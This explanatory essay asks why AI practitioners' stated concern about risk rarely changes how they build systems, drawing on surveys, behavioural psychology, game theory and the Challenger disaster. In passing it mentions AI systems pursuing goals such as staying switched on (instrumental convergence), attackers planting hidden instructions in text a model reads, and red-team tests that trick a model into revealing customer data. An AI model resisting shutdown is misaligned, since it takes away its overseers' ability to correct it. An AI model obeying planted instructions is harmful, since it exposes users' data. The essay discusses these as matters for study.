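# Why AI practitioners' stated concern about risk rarely changes how they build systems

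## What counts as concern, what counts as action, and how the gap is measured

Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems say the technology carries serious risks, but their daily engineering often looks much like that of colleagues who are not worried. Researchers have studied this gap through surveys, interviews, workplace observation, code records and experiments, with mixed results.

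An invented but ordinary case illustrates the gap. On Monday an engineer answers a survey and strongly agrees that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. On Thursday her team releases a new version of a model that answers customers' questions and can issue refunds. The company's release checklist includes an optional two-day safety test in which a colleague tries to trick the model into revealing other customers' data. She skips the test without anyone asking why.

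The engineer is a practitioner, someone whose job is to build, train, test or deploy AI systems, including researchers at companies. Her answer on Monday is a stated concern, which is what a practitioner says about AI risk in a survey, interview, meeting or letter. One example is the July 2026 letter from staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Her actions on Thursday are engineering behaviour, which is conduct at work that leaves a trace, such as code, tests, settings, documents, and delayed or stopped releases.

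If she meant to run the test and then did not, she shows an intention–behaviour gap, which is a failure to do what one intends. Her survey answer does not establish that she meant to, because a person can think a risk is serious without planning to spend two days on it. Even someone who states a plan may not follow it. Security researchers often use intention as a stand-in for behaviour, but *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (2024) cites earlier work that found a possible gap between the two and called for measuring both.

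The company's process matters as well as her opinions. Its default, meaning what happens when nobody chooses otherwise, is to release without the test. If the test had been a gate, a check that work must pass before moving to the next step, the release would have waited for a result whatever she thought about AI. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed a technology organisation for about 22 hours in 2023 for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI is responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability in AI products). A data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part she needed for her immediate task. A developer said she would use the risk templates only if the organisation required it. Another team filled in its templates after the fact, purely to show clients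 that it had complied, so a requirement can also produce paperwork too late to affect the design.

### Three kinds of concern

"AI risk" on a survey could mean at least three things. Some practitioners worry that humanity will go extinct or lose control of advanced AI. Others worry about harm from a product in use, such as a model that gives wrong medical advice or treats job applicants unfairly. Still others worry about security, where attackers steal a model, plant hidden instructions in the text it reads, or take over the tools it can operate.

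Concern about one kind of risk need not predict action on another, since the remedies hardly overlap. Checking a hiring model for bias does not protect it from attackers, and an engineer who fears some future system may have no current task that addresses that fear. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. The most concerned were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning and were thinking more about future superintelligent systems than about present failures. They were also less likely to work as engineers, so some of the people with the strongest stated concern have no product to test.

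Developers who are building a product tend to worry about problems with the product itself. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents, systems that can use software tools and take actions with little supervision. Nineteen of the 35 raised inaccuracy, 16 raised actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 10 raised threats to the tools and data that the agent could reach. The developers put these risks ahead of wider social effects such as job losses.

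The wording of a question also determines which concern a survey records. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a mid-2024 survey in which a different sample named the one thing that most worried them. Existential risk made up 3.4% of the answers, alignment and control (whether AI systems do what people want) 4.0%, and security 1.2%. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%. These results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% probability and still worry most about disinformation. But using the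 5% estimate as the measure of concern and security tests as the measure of action would compare two different subjects. It would be fairer to examine whether people who worry about data leaks check for them.

### Five explanations for the missing test

Several explanations could fit the engineer's week, and more than one may be true of her.

The simplest explanation is that her concern is weak, or is about something other than customer data. Agreeing with a survey statement takes little effort. In Field's survey, 77% agreed with the statement that the engineer endorsed on Monday, while 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. If this explanation is right, engineers who worry strongly about this kind of failure should run the test more often than other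 engineers do.

She may also not know what to do. Of Field's respondents, 58% had never heard of scalable oversight or knew only the name. It is the study of how people can supervise AI on work that they cannot easily check themselves. This is weak evidence, since an engineer can run a good test without knowing the term. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) offers evidence closer to daily work. Developers who used AI coding assistants had no formal guidance and invented their own safeguards, such as restricting the assistant's permissions or asking it about remaining security problems once the code worked. These safeguards were effective where developers applied them, but less experienced developers mostly had none. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, concludes that developers often do not even realise how many ethical decisions they make.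 If lack of knowledge is the explanation, training, better tools or a plain instruction should change what people build.

Someone who knows exactly what to test may still lack the time or authority to do it. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 of them. One engineer, whose manager wanted an app to track employees' locations, proposed switching the tracking off whenever they left the work site. The manager shared his worry about privacy but refused because the change was too much work. At IBM, 9 of the 35 developers told Lee and colleagues that they had put off safeguards for lack of time, and 15 described risks that belonged to other teams or fell outside what they saw as their job. More persuasion would do little for people in this position, but protected time or a required checkpoint might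 help.

A manager who approves two days of testing delays the release by two days, while much of the benefit goes to customers and the public, and a rival that skips the test releases first. This is a collective-action problem, in which all would gain if all acted but each loses by acting alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records the argument that developers' incentives are poorly aligned with thorough risk assessment, and it notes a lack of evidence on how far companies keep their voluntary commitments. Individuals face the same problem. One of Widder and colleagues' respondents turned down a contract on ethical grounds, and the company hired someone else. He came to think it would have been better to accept it and do the work badly. If this explanation is right, change depends on rules or customer demands that bind competitors too.

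The engineer may also have thought the matter through and concluded that continuing to build is the right response to the risk. On this view, advanced AI will arrive whether or not any one person or company takes part, and its safety depends on who builds it. If everyone who takes the danger seriously stays away, people who don't will do the work. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) records an early form of this worry, that groups unconcerned about risk would reach human-level AI faster and more cheaply. Worried people at the forefront can study the most capable systems, develop safeguards on them and set standards that others may copy. And if the benefits of AI are large, delaying them also does harm.

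Some evidence suggests that researchers combine these beliefs. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, and 51% thought artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) was inevitable. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). These group differences don't show how many individuals both fear the technology and want it soon. Someone who holds both views, and works at a frontier lab because of them, is acting on her concern.

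This position rests on the contestable assumptions that one more careful builder does not simply make rivals hurry, and that careful people have real influence once they are inside. It also suits people who earn their living by building AI, which is a reason to examine it closely but does not prove it wrong. It gives the engineer a reason to stay in the industry, and perhaps to oppose a pause, but little reason to skip a two-day test, because the argument relies on careful developers taking more care than others would. Skipping the test would make sense only if a two-day delay meant losing a lead that matters. So if practitioners who hold this view act on it, they should do more safety work than their colleagues but build no more slowly.

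### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method can separate these explanations.

- Self-report, through surveys and interviews, is the most direct way to learn what people believe and what reasons they give. It is a poor record of what they do. For *Developer Testing in The IDE*, researchers monitored 2,443 software engineers over two and a half years and found that they spent a quarter of their time on tests but thought it was half. *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022) reports that, of 55 IT workers who said that the expiry of a website's security certificate affected their trust in it, only 36 had inspected the certificate. Non-response adds a further problem. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the AI Impacts survey because he objected to its framing, as Scientific American's *AI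 Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts.

- Observed traces, such as code, logs and test records, show what people did without relying on their memory. They seldom show why. *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes* (2021) warns that a log of developers' actions without context can make their intent impossible to reconstruct. A release record with no safety test looks the same whether the engineer forgot, had no time, or tested the model somewhere that the record does not cover.

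- Random assignment means that a researcher decides by lot who gets a tool, an instruction or a default, so that a difference in results can tell cause from coincidence. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, allowed or forbade AI tools at random on 246 tasks. The 16 developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had raised it by 19%. That slowdown belongs to the tools of early 2025. In a later trial, METR (2026), the research organisation that ran both, estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a margin running from 38% less to 9% more. It warned that the true gain could be much higher, because the trial had missed some of the developers and tasks that AI helps most. Experiments can also stop short of the behaviour that matters. Nahar and colleagues found,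 in a controlled study of 29 practitioners, that vivid stories of unexpected harm led people to spend ten times as long identifying harms, but they did not measure whether anyone's product changed.

- Before-and-after comparison suits real workplaces, where drawing lots is often impractical. A company that turns an optional test into a gate can compare the releases of the year before with those of the year after. A new law, a scandal or a change of staff in the same period could produce the same difference, so the comparison is much stronger when a similar team kept the old rule.

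### Whether change is rare

Some evidence contradicts the claim that concern rarely changes how practitioners build systems. An engineer in Widder and colleagues' study reported an error in simulations of construction cranes, and the company investigated and corrected it. Another, uneasy about software that identifies people by their faces, narrowed his project to checking whether two pictures show the same person, partly by telling his managers that the team was too small for the harder task. Fourteen of the 35 IBM developers had built checks on their agents' actions. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, found across 161 studies that fairness testing and documentation have become more routine.

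These cases can't show how often concern leads to change, because Widder and colleagues sought out engineers with ethical concerns, and Lee and colleagues recruited developers who had already worked on the risks of their agents. To measure how rare change is, a researcher would need to count the occasions on which worried practitioners could have acted, including those on which they did nothing, and do the same for colleagues who are not worried. Suppose that worried engineers ran the optional test on 40% of releases and the others ran it on 10%. The worried engineers would still skip the test on most releases, but they would run it four times as often as the others.

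## What psychology, economics and organisation theory predict

If the engineer in the invented case did mean to run the two-day test, she had perhaps an even chance of doing it. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) estimates that people carry out about half of their intentions. Most of the mismatch between intentions and behaviour comes from people who plan to act and then don't, rather than from people who act without having planned to.

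A link between intention and action does not prove that one causes the other, since a person who already exercises will both intend to exercise next week and do it. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions, and compared what the treated and untreated groups did afterwards. They expressed each difference as an effect size, d:

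d = (average of treated group − average of control group) / standard deviation

Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals differ. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intentions, but only about 64% on behaviour. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

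Even the 0.36 may overstate what intentions achieve. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) points to 15 further experiments in which the treatment barely changed intentions (0.07) but behaviour still changed by 0.20, so treatments must also work in other ways, such as by making people confident that they can act. Later meta-analyses also found that behaviour changed less than intentions did. Across 11 experiments on physical activity, intentions changed by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15, and across 25 on activity or diet the figures were 0.64 and 0.41. Still, the treatments that changed intentions most also tended to change behaviour most, so persuasion does affect behaviour, but less than its effect on intentions would suggest.

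Much of this research concerns exercise, diet and other things that people can decide for themselves. Sheeran and Webb report that people act on their intentions less often when the action takes more time, resources or cooperation, so an engineer who needs two days and a colleague's help is less likely to follow through. Attitudes predict behaviour less well than intentions do, even when they concern that specific behaviour. In Conner and Norman's summary, the correlation with behaviour is 0.30 for attitudes and 0.42 for intentions. The engineer's survey answer was only about AI in general.

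People sometimes fail to act on an intention simply because they forget it. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young participants forgot an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when they had something else to attend to. Other people miss a brief opportunity, put off an unpleasant task or let a competing goal take over. Announcing an intention can make people less likely to act on it if it is part of how they want to be seen, because they may feel that the work is done once others have noticed. Engineers who speak publicly about safety may therefore not do more safety work.

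The best-tested remedy is an if-then plan, which ties an action to the moment when it should happen. An engineer might decide, "If I open a release ticket, I will book a tester first." Opening the ticket reminds her of the test, and she doesn't have to decide again under pressure. In a meta-analysis of 94 studies that Sheeran and Webb cite, such plans improved results by a d of 0.65 over intentions alone. A later meta-analysis of 642 tests found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome, with larger effects among people who were already strongly motivated. So a plan should help an engineer who keeps forgetting the test, but it can't free up two days for it or make her want to do it.

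### What the test costs her

An engineer with a good memory and a free calendar may still have little reason to run the test. Suppose that a leak of customer data would do $1 million of damage and that the test removes a 1% chance of one, so it prevents $10,000 of expected harm. It takes two eight-hour days at $125 an hour, or $2,000. Society gains $8,000 if she runs it. But only 1% of the harm would fall on her, through blame and a smaller bonus, while the two days come out of a schedule that she answers for. If she weighs only her own gains and losses, she runs the test when

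her share × expected harm prevented > her cost

| What changes | Her benefit | Her cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 | $2,000 | Skips |
| Her estimate of the harm doubles | $200 | $2,000 | Skips |
| The test takes half an hour | $100 | $62.50 | Runs |
| Her share rises to 25% | $2,500 | $2,000 | Runs |

She would change her mind if her estimate of the harm alone rose more than twentyfold, to over $200,000. She would also change it if her share were above 20%, or if the test took less than 48 minutes. But a half-hour test would have to prevent at least 62.5% of the harm to be worth the $62.50 it costs her.

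Concern does matter near the break-even point. Doubling her estimate of the harm is enough to make her run any test that takes between 48 and 96 minutes, such as a one-hour test costing $125. So on this model, worried engineers should differ from their colleagues mainly in cheap precautions and hardly at all in expensive ones. A study of delayed releases alone could miss the difference.

She may also care about the customers. If she counts each dollar of other people's losses as worth at least 20 cents to her, she runs even the two-day test. "Concern" can mean a higher estimate of the harm or a greater willingness to give something up for others, and in this example only the second changes what she does.

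Her employer makes a similar calculation but bears a different share of the harm. If lawsuits and lost customers would put 30% of the harm on the company, the test is worth $3,000 to it, so it has a reason to require the test even though she has no reason to run it voluntarily. At 10%, the test is worth $1,000 to the company, and neither of them wants it. An outsider such as a regulator, a court or a large customer would then have to raise the company's share or require the test.

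People at work seldom calculate costs and benefits. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) reviews research on why organisations break rules. One study it covers found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies. Staff mostly follow routines and attend to a few salient facts, and studies of penalties found weak deterrent effects or none. Shortening the test can therefore change the engineer's behaviour even if she never thinks about penalties, while a penalty has no effect on her unless she thinks about it.

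### When two labs compete

Rivals also affect the calculation. Suppose labs A and B must each choose between slowing down to test a model properly and racing to release it. The tables below show A's payoff first and B's second. Payoffs are in points and include everything each lab cares about, including safety. The numbers are again invented.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
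| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both labs would prefer 3 points each to 1 point each. But if B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will slow down. A can then expect

- 3p from slowing down
- 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1 from racing

Racing is better for A by one point, whatever p is. A would still do better by racing even if it learned that everyone at B is frightened, or became certain that B will slow down. The same holds for B, so both race.

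Suppose the leaders of both labs come to value winning without proper tests less, so that racing alone is worth 2 points to each lab instead of 4. If nothing else changes, the labs are now in an assurance game, in which each will slow down if it is sure enough that the other will.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still expects 3p from slowing down, but now expects only 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1 from racing. Slowing down is better whenever p is above one half. Two labs with these payoffs may still race if neither knows the other has changed its mind, so making the concern public helps. A joint statement or a frank meeting can raise p above one half, and then neither lab has a reason to race.

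Worry can affect a race by changing what the leaders want, and then by letting each side see that the other wants it too. Publicity achieves nothing if the worry hasn't changed what the leaders want. Labs in the prisoner's dilemma need different payoffs to cooperate in a single round, for example an enforced penalty of more than one point for racing. Without a penalty, they can still cooperate if they expect to face the same choice repeatedly, can see what the other did, and would answer one betrayal by racing from then on. With the original payoffs, this works as long as each round has more than a one-in-three chance of leading to another.

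Promises alone are unreliable even in the assurance game. A lab that plans to race gets 2 points if its rival slows down and 1 if it doesn't, so it has a motive to promise restraint falsely, which makes a way of checking valuable. Coordination is also harder with more labs. If there are ten labs, one racer is enough to spoil the outcome, and each lab is independently 90% likely to slow down, then the chance that all nine of a lab's rivals slow down is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, which is below the 50% it needs for slowing down to be its better choice.

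### Policies that leave the work unchanged

A lab that decides to slow down must still get its staff to do so. Companies often have a suitable policy already, but *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains how such a policy can exist for years without affecting daily work, a condition known as decoupling. An organisation needs the support of governments, customers and professional bodies, and wins it partly by having the departments and procedures they expect. Those procedures often interfere with the work. Enforcing them would be expensive and abandoning them would damage the organisation's reputation, so it keeps them on paper and lets people work as before. Managers then have a reason not to inspect too closely, because an inspection would reveal that staff don't follow the procedures.

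Decoupling, the gap between an organisation's formal policies and its actual work, doesn't require anyone to lie. Staff and outsiders assume in good faith that everyone is doing their job, and Meyer and Rowan thought this confidence might be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts. They expected decoupling where outsiders find it hard to judge the product, and included research and development units among their examples. AI safety seems a likely case, since a customer can't see whether a model would give away someone else's data. Nahar and colleagues saw one team complete risk templates after the fact to show clients, which fits the theory well.

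The main objection to this theory is that the more common and serious failure is a gap between means and ends, where people follow a procedure that doesn't achieve its purpose. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) makes this case, and argues that organisations now face growing pressure to do what their policies say. The engineer's company could require every team to run its test before each release, and customers' data could still leak because the test covers the wrong attack. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies. It found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons, some deliberately and others unintentionally, so an inspector who assumes bad faith will misread many of them.

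### How danger becomes normal

Staff can also create danger while following every rule. Vaughan concluded that this happened with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Earlier flights had damaged the O-rings, rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk.

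Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. When engineers found damage, they first treated it as a raised risk, then analysed it, fixed what looked like a local cause and declared the risk acceptable. They judged the next damage against this new standard instead of the original design, which allowed for none. Most flights came back with undamaged boosters, so each incident seemed isolated. Cost and schedule discouraged the long halt that more tests would have required. Senior managers were responsible for a vehicle with 60 million parts and relied on the engineers for everything they knew about the boosters.

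On the evening before the Challenger launch, the contractor's engineers advised against flying in the forecast cold. Thirty-four people at three sites discussed the advice by telephone. NASA managers found errors in the engineers' charts and challenged them harshly. The contractor's managers left the line to confer and returned with the advice reversed. Nobody at the other sites knew that the engineers still objected. The one participant who expected a catastrophe said nothing, in keeping with NASA's norms about who could speak. The group had the data to show that damage was associated with cold weather, but no one charted them until after the disaster, so the worried participants never presented the kind of evidence that NASA's procedure required.

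*The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998), a review of Vaughan's book on the disaster, objected that her word "mistake" excuses people who made avoidable choices. NASA had picked the joint design ranked lowest for engineering among four proposals, flown without a crew escape system and cut spending on safety tests. Allinson thought managers who put safety first would have listened to the two engineers who knew the seals best. He and Vaughan disagree more about blame than about events, though Vaughan also holds senior officials and politicians responsible for the pressure to fly. Their accounts lead to different remedies. Threatening individuals does little if, as Vaughan argues, they think they are behaving properly, whereas Allinson's account implies that other managers in the same positions would have stopped the launch. One disaster can't settle which account is right or show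 how often teams accept small faults without harm.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, gave a more general account of the same drift towards unsafe work. He described work as moving within a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push for efficiency and staff look for easier ways of doing things, and both tendencies move the work towards the safety boundary. Layers of protection hide this movement, because when several safeguards cover the same danger, dropping one has no visible effect. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge, for instance, people in charge of design, cargo, passengers and crew procedures had each made economies that looked sensible within their own area, but none of them could see the whole operation.

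Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns could counter the pressure towards unsafe work, but only while they lasted. He also thought that extra safety margin would not last, because people tend to use it up, as he believed they had with radar and anti-lock brakes. A team with a better safety tool might likewise release sooner. He had more hope in showing people where the limits of safe operation are and letting them practise near those limits.

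Rasmussen's model is hard to test. The edge of safe operation often becomes visible only after an accident, so an investigator can describe almost any disaster as a drift towards it. Firms that faced the same pressure and stayed safe never appear in the accident reports. Rasmussen also held that researchers must study control separately for each type of hazard, which limits what we can conclude about AI from his general model. He credited existing methods, including safety campaigns, with a high level of industrial safety, so drift is a tendency that organisations can resist with continuing effort.

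### Why prevention spreads slowly

A practice that one team adopts still has to spread to others. The communication scholar Everett Rogers held that how quickly people adopt an innovation depends partly on how they see five of its attributes. The two-day test does badly on most of these, especially compared with an AI coding assistant, which can be useful on the first afternoon.

- Relative advantage is how much better the new practice seems than the old one. The test brings an immediate delay and an uncertain benefit. For alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system do what people intend or for checking whether it does, the extra cost or lost capability goes by the name of alignment tax.
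- Compatibility is how well the practice fits existing habits and values. A two-day pause fits poorly into a team that releases every week.
- Complexity is how hard the practice is to understand and use. Tricking a model into revealing data takes skill that many teams lack.
- Trialability is whether people can try it on a small scale first. The engineer could test one feature before committing to the whole model.
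- Observability is whether others can see the results. A test that finds nothing leaves little to show.

Bertrand (2004), in *Diffusion of Innovations and HIV/AIDS*, applied the same attributes to HIV prevention measures. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, used the term "preventive innovations" for measures like these, which people must adopt now to avoid something unwanted later. He argued that they spread slowly, in part because the reward is delayed. The reward is also often invisible, because it is an event that does not happen.

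An engineer can learn little from experience here. If each untested release carries an extra 1% chance of a leak, as assumed earlier, an engineer who skips the test on 20 releases in a row has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no leak as a result. Her record looks the same as a careful colleague's, and she may reasonably conclude that the test is a waste of time. Repeated success misled NASA's engineers in much the same way.

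Tests have an advantage over many other forms of prevention because they sometimes produce visible results. If a tester gets the model to print a stranger's address, people can show that output to a manager and pass it on to the next team. By Rogers's reasoning, safety tests that often find real faults should spread faster than tests that nearly always pass, even if the latter guard against something much worse.

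### What should work, according to each theory

The theories disagree most about persuasion and rules. In the table, "coordination" means agreement among competing companies, and a dash means the theory makes no clear prediction.

| Theory | Persuasion | Lower cost | Changed rewards | Rules | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention–behaviour research | Works in part, better with an if-then plan | Works, since people act more often when acting is easy | – | – | – |
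| Cost to the individual | Works near the break-even point, or if people come to care more about others | Works | Works if people notice the reward | Work if skipping costs more than testing | – |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Fails unless it changes what racing is worth | Works if it removes the gain from racing | Works if racing no longer pays | Work if they bind both labs | Fails without enforcement or repeated dealings |
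| Assurance game | Works if each lab knows the other is persuaded | Helps by lowering the confidence needed | Helps in the same way | Work, with less enforcement | Works, especially with checks |
| Decoupling | Produces policies more than practice | Helps, as policy and work conflict less | Fails if it rewards paperwork | Fail without real inspection | Spreads similar policies, not similar practice |
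| Normalisation of deviance | Fades as risky choices turn out well | Helps if stopping to investigate is cheap | Penalties do little, since people think they comply | Not enough, since NASA followed its own | – |
| Drift | Works only while the pressure lasts | Helps, but teams may spend the saving on speed | Works if it offsets the push for efficiency | Erode unless people can see the safety edge | Helps by easing competitive pressure |
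| Diffusion | Slow when the benefit is invisible | Works, as do simplicity and small trials | Works best if the reward comes soon | – | – |

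## What surveys of AI researchers and engineers show

How much persuasion could change AI development depends partly on how worried practitioners already are, and survey results on this vary widely. In one survey, about half of AI researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something as bad at 10% or more. In another, about one in thirty named extinction as their main worry.

### How likely researchers think extinction is

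The higher figure comes from an October 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues during the previous year. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The team paid respondents and told them little about the subject beforehand. About 15% of the people it contacted took part.

The question in the first row below asked all respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each respondent then saw one of the other three questions.

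| Question | Answers | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| If machines one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, how likely is an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction? | 2,704 | 38% |
| How likely are AI advances to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 47% |
| How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause that outcome? | 661 | 51% |
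| How likely are AI advances to cause it within the next 100 years? | 655 | 41% |

The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 10% when the question mentioned loss of control and 5% when it didn't. The first figure should be no higher than the second, because losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction. Small changes in wording also affected forecasts of when machines would outperform people at everything. Respondents asked for the year by which this had a 50% chance of happening put it about 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities for set years implied 34 years. The extinction estimates are better evidence that researchers take extinction seriously than of how likely it is.

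Most respondents were optimistic despite their concern. 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Their concern also gave them no obvious reason to change their own work. 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. 54% said the danger that an advanced system does exactly what people ask for instead of what they want was a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think this problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one.

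These answers are three years old, and opinion in the field can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. Researchers became somewhat less worried about the worst outcome even as they came to expect powerful AI sooner, so progress since then has not necessarily made them more afraid.

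### Why another survey gives 3%

The lower figure comes from University College London (UCL). In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and offered no payment. About 5% completed the survey, and the final analysis covers 4,260 people, 77% of them at universities or research organisations. The team asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", rather than asking for a probability. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% mentioned existential risk.

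The 3% figure depends on how the team sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes sorting most of them by hand and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She also warns that the figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. The combined total for alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment is at most 12%, since one answer could fall into several categories. Some fears of catastrophe may also be counted under "malicious use", the largest category. Karanam found that few people who wrote about misuse explained what they had in mind, so the same words could refer to an email scam or an engineered virus.

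Even 12% is far below 38%, and much of the difference comes from how the questions were asked. A researcher who takes extinction seriously but worries more about disinformation would be counted only in the AI Impacts figure. The AI Impacts question also brings up extinction with people who might not have thought of it, while an open-ended question records only what comes to mind.

AI Impacts got results much closer to UCL's when it asked a similar question. Grace and colleagues had 1,345 respondents rate how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh by the share of respondents who thought it deserved extreme concern. The two groups of researchers may therefore disagree less than headlines suggest.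 Wording may not explain the whole difference, though, because the surveys also differed in date, payment and whom they invited.

Part of the dispute over the AI Impacts survey is whether its questions should be asked at all. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, told Scientific American that some questions required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He objected that the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction, and that such vague talk distracts from more urgent harms. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders who regard AI as an existential threat.

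Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that people should know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She also pointed out that she had published arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so the result is unlikely to have come from committed campaigners. However, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes.

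Dietterich's objection to the assumption explains less of the result than it seems to, because the question that contained the assumption produced the lowest share, 38%, while the extinction questions, which did not state it, produced between 41% and 51%. Van Erven's complaint matters more for engineering, because a probability of extinction by some unspecified route gives a developer nothing to test. The UCL question also has a weakness, because it cannot record anyone's second-greatest fear. Its designers also take a side in the dispute, arguing that policymakers should spend less time on speculative risks.

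The UCL question is probably the better predictor of what people do at work, because people with limited time tend to attend to what worries them most. But nearly a quarter of the answers concerned what other people do with AI after its release, through malice, misuse, overuse or blind trust. A developer who worries most about those uses may see little to fix in her own code. She might still accept some responsibility for them, since two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects in the real world.

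### Whether knowing more makes people worry more

If ignorance keeps concern about AI risk low, teaching might raise that concern. The evidence most often cited for this comes from a survey by Field, who emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Only 16% of the respondents worked in industry, and 9% in AI safety. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term means that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

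Respondents who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, which means the two answers share about 5% of their variation. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

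The data would look the same if worry came first and led people to read about safety. Most of the survey's safety researchers, who numbered only about ten, also came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that funded the survey. They knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics. Their answers could produce much of the correlation even if learning the terms never changed anyone's mind.

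Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better test of cause. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A five-minute reading is also a poor substitute for a course. Teaching may still increase concern, but Field's survey gives little reason to expect it.

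### What teams and start-ups say they do

Other surveys cover practice. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Two thirds came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the others responded to posts on forums and social networks. The posts have no response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw them. The team removed duplicates, answers that appeared to come from a chatbot, and questionnaires completed in under three minutes.

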